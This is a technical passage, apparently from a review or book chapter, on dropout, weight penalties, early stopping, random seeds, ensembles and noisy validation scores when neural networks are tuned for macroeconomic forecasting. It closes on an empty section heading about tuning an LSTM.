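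The equivalence is weaker for models that forecast the probability of a recession. In logistic regression, Wager and colleagues show that dropout's penalty for each observation is approximately proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability. This product is largest at 0.5 and close to zero near 0 or 1, so dropout favors confident predictions. It also favors predictors that are usually zero but informative when they are not. In a simulation with 50 such predictors, 1,000 useless ones and 75 training examples, dropout correctly classified 73 percent of cases in which a useful predictor was active, against 66 percent for a quadratic penalty. Over all cases, the figures were 55 and 53 percent. Standardized macroeconomic series are rarely zero, so this advantage may not carry over. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) adds that, in linear classification, the dropout penalty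 can stay bounded as the weights grow, whereas a quadratic penalty always grows without limit.

### Why the rate depends on layer size

If dropout removes each node in a layer of n nodes independently with probability p, the share of nodes it keeps has a standard deviation of √[p(1 − p)/n]. At a dropout rate of 0.2, this is 0.20 for a layer of four nodes and about 0.035 for a layer of 128. The 128-node layer nearly always keeps between 73 and 87 percent of its nodes. The four-node layer keeps all its nodes in 41 percent of training steps and loses all of them about once in 625 steps.

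The penalty formula also implies that a dropout rate tuned for one layer size is a poor choice for a very different one. The formula holds exactly for the last hidden layer of a network trained on squared errors, with the nodes' outputs in place of the predictors. If n nodes contribute equally to a total of c, the penalty is [p/(1 − p)] · c²/n. A rate of 0.2 therefore penalizes a four-node layer 32 times as heavily as a 128-node layer. The small layer would need a rate of about 0.008 to get the same penalty as the large one. Real nodes do not contribute equally, so these figures are only a guide.

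Klieber's *From reactive to proactive volatility modeling* and the paper *Who Saw It Coming?* both fix the dropout rate at 0.2 and the layer size at 400 nodes. That rate regularizes such wide layers only mildly.

### Dropout in recurrent networks

A recurrent network uses the same nodes for every month in the input window, so a forecaster using dropout has to decide whether to drop a new random set of nodes each month or the same set for the whole window.

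Drawing a new dropout mask each month interferes with the network's memory. Suppose a single node holds information from twelve months ago. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the node survives all twelve masks with a probability of 0.8¹², or about 7 percent. Over 48 months, the probability falls to about 0.002 percent. Rescaling keeps the average right, but only by multiplying the rare values that survive twelve months by almost 15, so the training signal from distant months becomes mostly noise. This is the worst case, since information can also pass from one node to another.

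In *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Gal and Ghahramani proposed using one mask for the whole sequence, so that each node is either on or off for every month. The network still cannot rely on any single node, but the remaining nodes can carry information from month to month without interruption. In an LSTM, drawing a new mask each month does less damage if the masks affect only the values that enter the gates and not the memory that the gates carry forward.

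Using a single dropout mask for each sequence can still remove too much of a small hidden state. Paranhos's LSTM for macroeconomic series has a hidden state of two values, so a dropout rate of 0.2 would switch off one of them in 32 percent of the training sequences and both in 4 percent.

### Penalties on squared weights

A quadratic penalty adds λ Σ w² to the training loss, where w are the weights and λ is the penalty strength. Each training step then shrinks every weight slightly before applying the correction from the data, which is why researchers often call the method weight decay. A weight stays large only if the corrections from the data keep offsetting the shrinkage.

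The same λ can have different effects in different networks. Chi and colleagues, who penalize the weights in all layers, point out that adding layers changes the shrinkage even in a linear network. In a chain of two layers with one node each, the overall effect β is the product of two weights. For a given β, the smallest possible sum of the squared weights is 2|β|. Penalizing the squared weights therefore amounts to penalizing the absolute size of β, which can set weak effects to zero instead of shrinking all effects in proportion.

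Chi and colleagues add the weight penalty to a sum of losses over all months, so a fixed λ constrains the weights less as the sample grows. With 768 months, the penalty has less than a third of the influence per month that it had with 240. Dropout at a fixed rate does not weaken in this way, because its penalty grows with the number of observations.

### Early stopping

Training usually starts from small weights and fits the strongest patterns first. In a linear regression that starts from zero, take a combination of predictors that has variance d and is uncorrelated with the others. After k steps of size s on half the mean squared error, its coefficient has reached a share

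1 − (1 − sd)ᵏ

of its least-squares value. With 1,000 steps of size 0.01, the share is nearly 100 percent for a combination with variance 1 and about 10 percent for one with variance 0.01. A suitable ridge penalty would leave 91 and 9 percent. Stopping early therefore works much like a penalty, and in macroeconomic data it favors the large common movements of the business cycle over the peculiarities of single series.

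With early stopping, the computer measures the loss on held-out observations after each pass through the training data. It stops training when the loss has not improved for a set number of passes, called the patience, and usually restores the weights from the best pass. Klieber uses a patience of 15 and at most 100 passes.

The observations held out to decide when to stop training cannot also train the weights, and in a time series they are usually the most recent ones. Németh and Hadházi nowcast US GDP growth, which means they estimate it for the current quarter before the official figure appears. For their first nowcast, for the first quarter of 2012, they trained on the 200 quarters from 1960 to 2009 and used the eight quarters of 2010 and 2011 to decide when to stop. The window then moved forward one quarter at a time, so the weights were never trained on the latest eight quarters. The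 collapse of output in the second quarter of 2020 did not enter the training sample until the nowcast for the third quarter of 2022. Until then it was one of the eight quarters used to decide when to stop, and it was so extreme that it probably dominated that decision.

A longer held-out sample would make the stopping decision less erratic but leave the weights fitted to even older data. Forecasters can still use the held-out observations by recording the best number of training passes and then retraining on the whole sample for that number of passes. This assumes that the best number stays the same with more data and new starting weights.

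Chi and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the number of training passes. They train for 500 passes in the first month and 100 in each later month, starting from the previous month's weights. Because the passes add up over the years, limited training restrains the network less and less, and most of the restraint has to come from the penalty.

### Different settings, same forecasts

Dropout, weight penalties and early stopping all shrink the network's response to the data, so they can substitute for one another. Suppose the best forecast from a linear model with standardized, uncorrelated predictors keeps 80 percent of each least-squares coefficient. A dropout rate of 0.2, a penalty of 0.25 per observation, or 160 training steps of size 0.01 would each produce this shrinkage, as would a dropout rate of 0.1 combined with a penalty of 0.14. These models make identical forecasts, so they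 have the same error on any validation sample.

Networks show a similar pattern. In the simulations in *Analysis of dropout learning regarded as ensemble learning* (2017), dropout and a tuned quadratic penalty gave almost the same error. The paper describes dropout's lack of a setting to tune as an advantage, but the dropout rate also needs tuning unless the forecaster accepts a fixed one. Chi and colleagues found that networks with the same complexity index forecast unemployment about equally well, so choosing by the index alone gave results very similar to searching all combinations of design and penalty. They warn that this may not hold for other data, and their search did not include dropout.

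When many combinations of dropout rate, weight penalty and stopping point score about equally well, chance variation in the validation sample determines which one ranks first. The winning dropout rate is then weak evidence about the economy or about which rate will work best next year. The choice can still matter in a crisis, because the three methods treat minor patterns in correlated predictors differently. Two networks that agree in ordinary months may therefore disagree when series that usually move together suddenly diverge.

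### Tuning a recession model by random search

Chung (2023), in *Inside the black box*, forecast US recessions with feed-forward networks, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs), using 25 predictors as they stood at each forecast origin. The search covered these settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 1, 2 |
| Nodes per layer | 16, 32, 64 |
| Observations per training step | 16, 32, 64 |
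| Dropout rate | 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1 |
| Recurrent dropout rate | 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1 |
| Penalty strength | 0, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Step size | 0.01, 0.001 |

These values allow 3,888 combinations, of which Chung tried 60 at random each time. Sixty draws have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the best 5 percent. "Best" here means the best validation score, and the search still has to pick out the good combination from the other 59. Only one combination in 36 has both dropout rates at zero, so a search has an 18 percent chance of never trying a recurrent network without dropout.

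Chung validated on blocks of 128 months, long enough for each to contain a recession, and always trained on earlier data. By the paper's formula, the first search, with data up to October 2006, had two blocks. One contained the 1990–91 recession and the other the 2001 recession, each with eight recession months. Chung used the same blocks for early stopping, ending training after five passes without improvement. This makes the scores too optimistic, because each network is scored at the pass where it did best on the block.

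The test sample runs from November 2006 to October 2021. The table shows the F₁ score, which combines the share of recession months that a model detected with the share of its recession predictions that were correct. A perfect score is 1. The logit is a linear model for probabilities, and the ridge logit adds a quadratic penalty.

| Months ahead | Logit | Ridge logit | Feed-forward | LSTM | GRU |
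|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

Chung concludes that the results strongly support LSTMs and GRUs. But adding only a penalty to the linear model raises its score by more than 0.3 at one, three and six months, which fits the finding of Chi and colleagues that shrinkage matters more than nonlinearity. The GRU scores much higher than the ridge logit at one, three and twelve months, but well below it at six months. That drop is hard to explain economically and may come from the settings or starting weights at that horizon. The test sample also has only 20 recession months, 18 of them from one recession. Chung does not list the selected dropout rates or compare the tuned networks with versions without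 dropout, so dropout's contribution is unknown.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Németh and Hadházi use Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps dropout on during forecasting. They run the same data through the trained network about 100 times with different masks, take the average as the nowcast, and treat the spread as a measure of uncertainty. Their network is convolutional, so it applies the same small set of weights to successive stretches of the input window.

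They tested it on the 44 quarters from 2012 to 2022, using the data available at the time. The ratio of its RMSE to that of a linear factor model was 0.90 with data from the first month of the quarter, 0.68 with data from the second and 0.59 with data from the third. Only the third-month improvement was statistically significant, and only at the 10 percent level. For Bayes by Backprop, which has twice as many values to estimate because it learns a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, the ratios were 1.32, 0.92 and 0.61.

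Much of the gain comes from the second and third quarters of 2020. In the third quarter, GDP grew by 7.5 percent; the factor model's last nowcast was 3.1 percent and Monte Carlo dropout's was 8.4 percent. Without these two quarters, the relative RMSE would be about 0.86 instead of 0.59, based on the published figures.

The measure of uncertainty is less convincing. The nowcast for the second quarter of 2020, made with the April data file, was −0.7 percent with a standard deviation of 0.5. GDP fell by 8.2 percent, almost 16 standard deviations below the nowcast. Growth was also more than two standard deviations from the nowcast in several quarters before the pandemic. The spread measures how much the nowcasts of the thinned networks differ, but it leaves out the part of GDP growth that no network could predict.

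The spread also depends on the settings. If dropout applies to the last hidden layer, the standard deviation of the forecast is

√{[p/(1 − p)] Σ wⱼ²hⱼ²}

where hⱼ is the output of node j and wⱼ its weight in the forecast. A higher rate widens the spread, and a larger layer whose nodes share the work narrows it, even if the economy is no more or less predictable. Extreme data widen it too, because they produce large node outputs. Németh and Hadházi interpret the wider intervals of 2020 as a sign that the network had learned how uncertainty changes over time, but some of the widening would occur in any network that forecast such large movements with dropout switched on.

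## Random starting weights and averaging over networks

Monte Carlo dropout varies the forecasts of a single trained network. Forecasts also vary between networks trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds. The usual remedy is an ensemble, which averages the forecasts of many separately trained networks.

### Why two runs differ

The seed determines the starting weights, which nodes dropout switches off and, if each training step uses only a random batch of observations, which observations are in the batch. The batches and the dropped nodes slightly change each update to the weights, so even two runs with the same starting weights diverge if their batches or dropped nodes differ. Under early stopping, they may also end after a different number of passes through the data.

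The error can have more than one minimum, even in a network with a single rectified linear node and no constants, whose forecast is v · max(0, wx). In this example, the predictor x takes the values −1, 0 and 1, and the target is 1, 0 and 1. If v and w both start positive, the node responds only to x = 1, so training fits that observation exactly and leaves the forecast for x = −1 at zero. If v starts positive but w starts negative, training fits the observation at x = −1 exactly and leaves the forecast for x = 1 at zero. Both networks end with a mean squared error of 1/3, and no series of small improvements leads from one to the other. For a new observation of x = 2, the first network forecasts 2 and the second forecasts 0.

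A second node makes a perfect fit possible, but only if the two nodes start with opposite signs, which happens half the time. With eight nodes, the chance that all start with the same sign is below 1 percent. A wider layer therefore makes it easier to fit the past from any starting point. It can also fit the past in more ways, and these can give different forecasts for predictor values that are not in the training sample.

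### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues (2022) called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data but behave differently on new data. Paranhos links the sensitivity of neural forecasts to this work.

Even a linear model can show how random starting weights lead to different forecasts. Suppose the forecast is β₁a + β₂b, where a and b are standardized series that were identical throughout the training and validation samples. Their true combined effect is 1. Because the series are identical in training, each training step changes both coefficients by the same amount, and the difference between the coefficients stays at its random starting value. Starting values of 0.3 and −0.1 for β₁ and β₂ end at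 0.7 and 0.3, while −0.2 and 0.2 end at 0.3 and 0.7. The two models make identical forecasts throughout the validation sample, so their validation scores are the same under any measure. If a then falls to −3 in a crisis while b rises to 1, the first model forecasts −1.8 and the second −0.2.

In this example, a small quadratic penalty solves the problem by shrinking the difference between the coefficients to zero. Both runs then end with both coefficients near 0.5 and forecast about −1. Without a penalty, the starting values can persist even if the series differ slightly, because training only slowly adjusts the coefficients on combinations of predictors that vary little.

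### The experiment with 1,400 starts

Paranhos measured how much the starting weights matter by comparing each of the 1,400 networks behind her averaged inflation forecasts with the ensemble itself, one month and 24 months ahead. She had chosen the number 1,400 to suit her computer's processors. For network k and month t, the difference in squared errors is

d(k,t) = e(k,t)² − e(ens,t)²

where e(k,t) is the error of the single network and e(ens,t) that of the ensemble. A positive value favors the ensemble. Dividing the average of d over the test months by its standard error gives the Diebold-Mariano statistic, which tests whether two forecasts are equally accurate. Each network type thus has 1,400 statistics per horizon.

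On average across network types and horizons, about 60 percent of the single networks were significantly less accurate than the ensemble at the 5 percent level. Apart from a few outliers, the rest did not differ significantly from it. A second test, designed for when one model contains the other, led to the same conclusions.

Part of this result is arithmetic. In any month, the average squared error of the single networks equals the squared error of the ensemble plus the variance of the forecasts across networks. The ensemble therefore has a lower mean squared error than its members do on average, unless they all make the same forecasts. In the experiment, the gap was also usually large compared with the month-to-month noise in the errors, so a forecaster who trained only one of these networks would more likely than not have had a significantly worse forecast than the ensemble's.

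The statistics varied most for Paranhos's largest network, the feed-forward one on 118 macroeconomic series, and much less for the feed-forward network on consumer prices, which has about a tenth as many weights. Paranhos suggests that larger networks may be less stable, all else equal. But the two networks also differ in their inputs, and 118 closely related series can be combined in many more interchangeable ways than ten price series can. The experiment cannot separate the effect of network size from the effect of the inputs. Paranhos also ran it only on the large versions of her networks, so she did not test whether four nodes per layer would have made the forecasts steadier.

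Chi and colleagues, by contrast, state that the unemployment forecasts of their small, penalized networks were robust to the seed. The two findings are compatible because a strong penalty leaves much less room for different starting weights to produce different forecasts. Sensitivity to the seed seems to depend on how tightly the settings restrict the network.

### The variance of an average

Suppose K networks make forecasts that each have variance s², and any two of them have correlation c. The variance of the sum is the K variances plus the K(K − 1) covariances, each equal to c·s². Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average:

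[K·s² + K(K − 1)·c·s²]/K² = c·s² + (1 − c)·s²/K.

Only the second term shrinks as the ensemble grows. The variance here measures how much the forecast would change across different training samples and seeds. Networks trained on the same sample with independent seeds are correlated only because they share the data, so the first term is the variance due to the sample and (1 − c)·s² is the variance due to the seed.

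Suppose a single network's inflation forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, so that s² is 0.25, and c is 0.6. The sample then contributes 0.15 to the variance and the seed 0.10. The last column of the table shows the typical difference between two forecasters' average forecasts if each trained K networks on the same data with different seeds. The variance of that difference is 2(1 − c)·s²/K.

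| Networks averaged | Standard deviation of the forecast | Standard deviation of the difference between two ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.447 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.141 |
| 100 | 0.389 | 0.045 |
| 1,400 | 0.387 | 0.012 |

Ten networks bring almost all the gain in accuracy. Adding more mainly makes the forecast reproducible.

Averaging also does not reduce any bias that the networks share. Suppose every network has learned from decades of low inflation and forecasts about 2 percent, but a change in the economy pushes inflation to 6 percent. The expected squared error is 4² + 0.25, or 16.25, for a single network and 16.15 for an ensemble of 1,400. The networks would agree closely and all be wrong, so a narrow spread across seeds does not indicate that the forecast is reliable.

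### Averaging over resampled data

Training each network on a different part of the data can reduce the correlation c. But each network then has less data to learn from, which raises s², so the average improves only if the fall in c outweighs the rise in s².

Goulet Coulombe, Frenette and Klieber (2023), in *From Reactive to Proactive Volatility Modeling with Hemisphere Neural Networks*, combine this method with fixed, rather than tuned, values for the layer size, dropout rate and patience. Their Hemisphere Neural Network has two branches after its first layers, one for the expected value of the target and one for the variance of the forecast error. They train the network 1,000 times, each time on a random 80 percent of the sample, and average the results. They draw blocks of eight consecutive quarters because a network trained on the quarters on either side of a missing one could easily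 predict it.

Each quarter is missing from the training samples of about 200 of the 1,000 networks, and averaging those networks gives a forecast for that quarter. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use the errors of these forecasts to set the general level of the predicted variance, because a large network's errors on its own training data can be close to zero. They call 1,000 runs "a supreme overkill" for ordinary forecasts, but they need that many to have enough networks for each past quarter. The networks also trained on later quarters, so these forecasts are not a pseudo-out-of-sample exercise.

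The results were unstable over time even with 1,000 fits. For inflation one quarter ahead, the network's relative RMSE was 0.94 when the test sample covered 2007 to 2019, but 1.14 when it ran to 2022. The LSTM version's was 0.93 in both samples. The type of network mattered more after 2019 than any remaining variation between seeds, although the longer sample adds only twelve quarters.

Resampling can also enlarge the training sample of a single network. A moving-block bootstrap cuts a series into overlapping blocks of consecutive months, draws blocks at random and joins them into an artificial history. *Inflation Forecasting* (2025) used this method to expand an LSTM's training data for US inflation. It also tested versions in which the lasso, a linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, first selected the predictors. The LSTMs still tended to forecast less accurately than the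 lasso, an autoregression and a seasonal time-series model over 2010–2023. The researchers left the LSTM out at the one-month horizon because of initialization problems.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the LSTM, whose settings were chosen using data up to 1997, while those of the other machine-learning models were chosen using data up to 2010. Still, there is good reason to expect little from augmentation, because artificial histories contain the same recessions and oil shocks as the real one and so add observations but no independent information. They can make a network less likely to memorize the exact order of events, but the joins between blocks also create sudden jumps that never happened.

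### Networks with random weights that training never changes

Echo state networks make the effect of random weights easier to study. They are a recurrent version of the random feature model. The weights inside the recurrent part, called the reservoir, keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the final linear formula, usually by ridge regression. With a positive penalty, this regression has exactly one solution, so two networks with the same settings differ only because their reservoirs have different random weights.

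In *From Many Models, One*, Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2026) used such networks to forecast US GDP growth one quarter ahead from 33 monthly and daily series. They compared four designs, two with a single reservoir and two with separate reservoirs for monthly and daily data. For each design they drew 1,000 random networks, estimated the forecast formulas on data from 1990 to 2007, and tested them on the 48 quarters from 2008 to 2019.

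The study combined the networks' forecasts in several ways. The simple average gives every network the same weight. Follow-the-leader uses only the network with the smallest total squared error so far in the test period, and can switch to another each quarter. The study also picked one network per design by its error on validation data from before 2008 and kept it throughout. It repeated the whole procedure with 100 sets of 1,000 networks to check that the results did not depend on one lucky set.

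The table gives mean squared errors divided by that of a constant forecast equal to average growth in the estimation sample, so 0.73 corresponds to a relative RMSE of about 0.85. A simple autoregression has a ratio of 0.76.

| Design | Simple average | Best in validation | Follow-the-leader | Median test rank of the validation winner, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reservoir, 30 nodes | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 22 |
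| One reservoir, 120 nodes | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 13 |
| Two reservoirs, version A | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 6 |
| Two reservoirs, version B | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 29 |

The simple average does worst in every row. Ballarin and colleagues also varied the penalty and the speed at which the reservoir updates, which gave 16 set-ups. In all 16, the network that did best in validation had a lower average error than the simple average, and follow-the-leader had an even lower one. This contradicts the usual advice to average over seeds and never pick a single network.

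The likely reason is that random reservoirs differ permanently in quality. The variance formula assumes that all networks are equally good apart from chance, but a reservoir that suits GDP data keeps its advantage because its weights never change. In a fully trained network, the starting weights affect the forecast only through the minimum that training reaches. Adding a few months of data can change that minimum, so a seed that worked well last year may have no advantage after retraining. Paranhos also considers it plausible that the best starting values change over time.

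Poor networks also hurt a simple average. In the main experiment with version B of the two-reservoir design, mixing networks with different penalties and update speeds raised the simple average's relative squared error from 0.73 to 0.83. About a fifth of the networks in the mixture had such a strong penalty that their forecasts stayed close to zero. Follow-the-leader could exclude them, and its error fell from 0.59 to 0.47.

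However, all 100 repetitions used the same 48 quarters, so they show that the result holds for other random networks but not that it would hold in another period. The financial crisis came at the start of the test, and the large forecast errors it caused probably strongly influenced which network led afterward. Ballarin and colleagues also derive theoretical guarantees for follow-the-leader, but these assume that each network's expected error stays constant over time. A change in the economy could break that assumption.

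*Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (Häußer, 2026) found much smaller differences between seeds. It tested 30 seeds on 2,400 monthly and 1,200 quarterly series from a forecasting competition. The series cover business, finance and demography as well as macroeconomics, and each network used only the past of the series it was forecasting. Häußer divided each network's mean absolute error by the training-data error of a forecast that repeats the value from a year earlier. The average ratio ranged across seeds from 0.878 to 0.907 for monthly series and from 1.078 to 1.089 for quarterly series.

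These narrow ranges are a poor guide to the risk of forecasting a single series, because good and bad luck cancel out over thousands of series. Häußer shows individual series whose forecasts clearly change with the seed. The worst seed for the monthly series ranked last mainly because of one extreme failure, with an error ratio of 60.4. The largest ratio for any other seed was below 8.5.

Häußer chose the settings using seed 42, which then ranked first of 30 seeds for monthly series and tied for first for quarterly series. If all the seeds were equally good, this would happen about once in 450 times. Häußer warns against concluding that seed 42 is superior. The search had compared 1,320 combinations of settings on these same series with seed 42, so it favored combinations that happened to suit that seed.

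### How many seeds to use and report

The number of networks needed depends on how precise the forecast has to be. If v is the variance of single-network forecasts across seeds, the average of K networks has a standard deviation of √(v/K) from the seed alone. To keep this below a tolerance τ, the forecaster needs

K ≥ v/τ².

With v = 0.10, as in the earlier example, the seed's effect is about 0.1 percentage points for ten networks, 0.05 for 40, and 0.01 for 1,000. A forecaster can estimate v from a first batch of 20 or 30 networks before deciding whether to train more. A difference in accuracy between two models means little if it is smaller than the difference between two ensembles of the same model.

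Detecting rare failures requires more seeds. If one seed in 30 produces an extreme error, a study with ten seeds has only a 29 percent chance of including one, and it takes 89 seeds to raise the chance to 95 percent. Ten seeds are a reasonable minimum for an average, but a study that claims its network is robust should report the results of at least 30 single networks, including the worst, alongside those of the ensemble. It should also use the same ensemble size in validation and testing. Averaging removes part of the variance that makes flexible networks risky, so the best settings for an ensemble may be too flexible for a single network.

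Picking the seed with the lowest validation error makes the seed another tuned setting. Paranhos did this when she needed one set of weights to study what her LSTMs had learned, but she kept the ensemble for her forecasts. With 1,400 candidates, part of the best seed's validation score is luck. Researchers who select a seed should count the seeds among the combinations they tried, choose before looking at the test sample, and report the ensemble's results too. Tuning ten layer sizes with 1,400 seeds each means comparing 14,000 networks on the same few years of validation data.

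## Choosing settings from a noisy validation score

Forecasters usually choose layer sizes, dropout rates and input windows by searching for the combination with the lowest validation error. That error is an average over a limited number of months, so it is only an estimate of how accurate the network will be. Its sampling error is often larger than the true differences in accuracy between the combinations.

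### How precise the score is

Suppose a network's forecast errors are independent and normally distributed with variance σ². Each squared error then has mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴, so the mean of V squared errors has a standard deviation of

σ² · √(2/V).

With five years of monthly validation data, V is 60 and the standard deviation of the validation score is 18 percent of the true value. A network with a true mean squared error of 1.00 would score below 0.82 or above 1.18 about a third of the time. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as much data, or 20 years.

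Macroeconomic errors usually include more extreme values than normally distributed errors do. If κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, each squared error has variance (κ − 1)σ⁴. Normal errors have a kurtosis of 3. A few crisis months can easily raise the kurtosis to 9, which doubles the standard deviation of the score to 37 percent.

Correlation between successive errors also makes the score less precise. If normally distributed errors k months apart have correlation rᵏ, their squares have correlation r²ᵏ. With r = 0.5, the score's standard deviation rises from 18 to 24 percent. It rises to about 50 percent for monthly forecasts of twelve-month growth, even if the monthly shocks are independent, because the twelve-month periods overlap.

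### The bias from picking the lowest score

Suppose a forecaster compares 100 equally good networks whose scores have independent errors. The lowest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. With 60 validation months, the best-scoring network's mean squared error therefore looks about 46 percent lower than its true value, even though the network is no better than the other 99. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes the same bias in the measured performance of the best-scoring machine-learning model.

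In practice the scores are correlated because all the networks forecast the same months. A shock that no network could foresee raises every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so only the part of the error that differs between candidates creates the bias. If each score has standard deviation s and any two scores have correlation c, the expected bias is

m(N) · s · √(1 − c)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal values. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives an equivalent formula. The table applies it to 60 validation months, with s at 18 percent.

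| Candidates | m(N) | Bias, independent scores | Bias, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 28% | 9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 46% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 59% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 70% | 22% |

These figures assume that the scores are normally distributed. The distribution of a mean over 60 squared errors is somewhat skewed, with a shorter tail on the low side, which reduces the 46 percent to about 40 percent.

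A larger grid raises the bias because it offers more chances of a lucky score, although each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. More varied candidates also raise it. With 100 candidates, lowering the correlation between them from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the bias from 14 to 20 percent, slightly more than adding 900 candidates would. A search that mixes small and large layers, short and long windows, and weak and strong dropout may therefore be more biased than a finer search over one penalty.

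### Why a few more months can change the choice

The noise also makes the ranking unreliable. With 60 validation months and a correlation of 0.9, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 8 percent of the mean squared error. A network whose true error is 3 percent lower than another's would then score better only 64 percent of the time. Raising this to 95 percent would take about 1,200 validation months, which is more than the FRED-MD history contains.

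A single month can reverse a close ranking. Suppose the leading network has a mean squared error of 1.00 over 60 months and the runner-up has 1.01, so their total squared errors are 60.0 and 60.6. In the next month the leader misses by 2.0 and the runner-up by 1.8, which adds 4.00 and 3.24 to those totals. The runner-up now has the lower total, 63.84 against 64.00.

The settings with the best and second-best validation scores can be very different, because different combinations can restrain a network about equally. A small change in the evidence might therefore switch the choice from 16 nodes, no dropout and a 12-month window to 128 nodes, a dropout rate of 0.4 and a 48-month window.

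Forecasters should be especially careful about reading economic meaning into the chosen window. Qian and Qian (2026), in *When Does Forecasting Reveal Temporal Structure?*, studied how well forecast errors identify the true delay between a cause and its effect. They prove that the true delay always gets the lowest score if its real advantage over every alternative is more than twice the largest error in any candidate's score. In 450,000 simulated selections, all 97,238 that met this condition were correct, and 19 percent of the others were wrong. With real data, forecasters don't know the advantage or the errors, so a narrow win for a 48-month window is poor evidence that events from four years ago still affect inflation.

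### An optimistic score and a poor choice of model

Noise in the validation score makes the winning network look more accurate than it is, and it can lead the forecaster to pick a network when the search included a better one. The first problem can occur without the second. In the example of the 100 equally good networks, the winner's score is far too low, but no other choice would have been better.

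If the candidates do differ, some of the winner's apparent advantage is real. Let their true mean squared errors be normally distributed with standard deviation τ. The real share of the apparent advantage is then, on average,

τ² / [τ² + s²(1 − c)].

With τ at 3 percent, 60 validation months and a correlation of 0.9, the share is 21 percent. Among 100 candidates, the network with the lowest validation error scores about 16 percent below the average true error, but its true error is only 3.5 percent below that average. The best network in the search has a true error 7.5 percent below the average. Choosing by validation error is therefore better than picking at random, but it captures less than half of the possible gain.

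Under the same assumptions, searching 1,000 candidates would raise the true gain to 4.5 percent and the apparent gain to 21 percent. A larger grid can therefore improve the forecast while making the score more misleading. This no longer holds if the added candidates are worse on average or have noisier scores, as very flexible networks often do.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, demonstrated both harms with kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear method that is not a neural network. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 64 observations and tuned the settings on each by cross-validation. The average validation error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the later steps fitted the settings to random quirks of the sample.

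In another simulation, Cawley and Talbot kept the training data fixed and changed only the validation sample. With 64 validation observations, the selected models ranged from severely underfitted to severely overfitted. With 256, the chosen settings clustered much more closely around the best ones.

They also used thirteen benchmark datasets to compare a version with two settings against one with a separate scale setting for every predictor. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse, but it was significantly more accurate on only one dataset. On the heart-disease data, which had 170 training observations and 13 predictors, the flexible version had the better validation score but misclassified 22.8 percent of test cases, against 16.7 percent for the simple version.

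To measure the optimism in the score, Cawley and Talbot compared two ways of estimating the error of the simple version. In one, they chose the settings once on all the data and then cross-validated with those settings fixed. In the other, they repeated the choice within each training sample. Choosing once gave a lower error estimate on all thirteen datasets. The gap was often as large as the typical difference between competing methods, and reached 1.2 percentage points on the breast-cancer data.

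### How often validation finds the best model

*Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2023) compared several validation methods on 3,111 time series. It measured how often each method picked the best forecasting model and how much accuracy was lost when it didn't. The methods did significantly better than random selection, but their success rate was still low.

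Failing to select the best model usually increased the error only slightly. On average, the selected model's error was 0.28 to 0.58 percent higher than the best model's, depending on the validation method. The difference was probably small because several of the models were nearly as good as the best. No validation method was considerably better than the others overall, although their relative performance depended on the length of the series.

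The candidates included a small feed-forward network but no recurrent ones, so the averages do not show how much accuracy an LSTM loses from a poorly chosen dropout rate or window. Averaging may also obscure rare but large losses on individual series.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, looked for such losses in the published records of seven large tuning studies. They call it overtuning when a search replaces its current best candidate with one that has a better validation score but a higher test error. They left out searches that never improved noticeably on the first or default settings. About 60 percent of the remaining searches showed no overtuning. In about 10 percent, it was severe enough that the final choice was worse than the starting settings.

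In the most closely analyzed part of the data, neural networks had about 3.3 times the odds of overtuning of a penalized linear model. Using 5,000 observations instead of 500 roughly halved the odds. Those datasets contain separate cases rather than successive months, so a macroeconomic sample of 500 months may be more prone to overtuning than the smallest of them.

### Grid, random and Bayesian search

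A grid search tries every combination of the values listed for each setting. It is easy to reproduce, but the number of combinations multiplies with each added setting, so five values for each of five settings make 3,125 combinations. It also wastes trials if only one or two settings matter. A grid of 100 trials over two settings tests just ten values of each, whereas 100 random draws can test 100.

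Random search lets the forecaster fix the number of trials in advance, as Chung did by drawing 60 of 3,888 combinations. The result also depends on which combinations the search draws.

Bayesian search uses the results so far to choose which settings to try next. It fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, that predicts the score of each untested combination of settings and the uncertainty of that prediction. It then tests a combination whose predicted score is either good or very uncertain. This saves computing time when each trial is slow, but it doesn't add any months to the validation data. A score that is good by chance can also lead the search to run more trials on similar settings.

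Schneider and colleagues compared two Bayesian methods with random search over 250 trials. The Bayesian methods overtuned slightly more often, but when they did, the overtuning was about a quarter smaller, perhaps because their surrogate models smooth out some of the noise. Only one of them found significantly better settings than random search. The choice of search method therefore seems to matter less than the amount of validation data.

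### An LSTM tuned on 31 years of data

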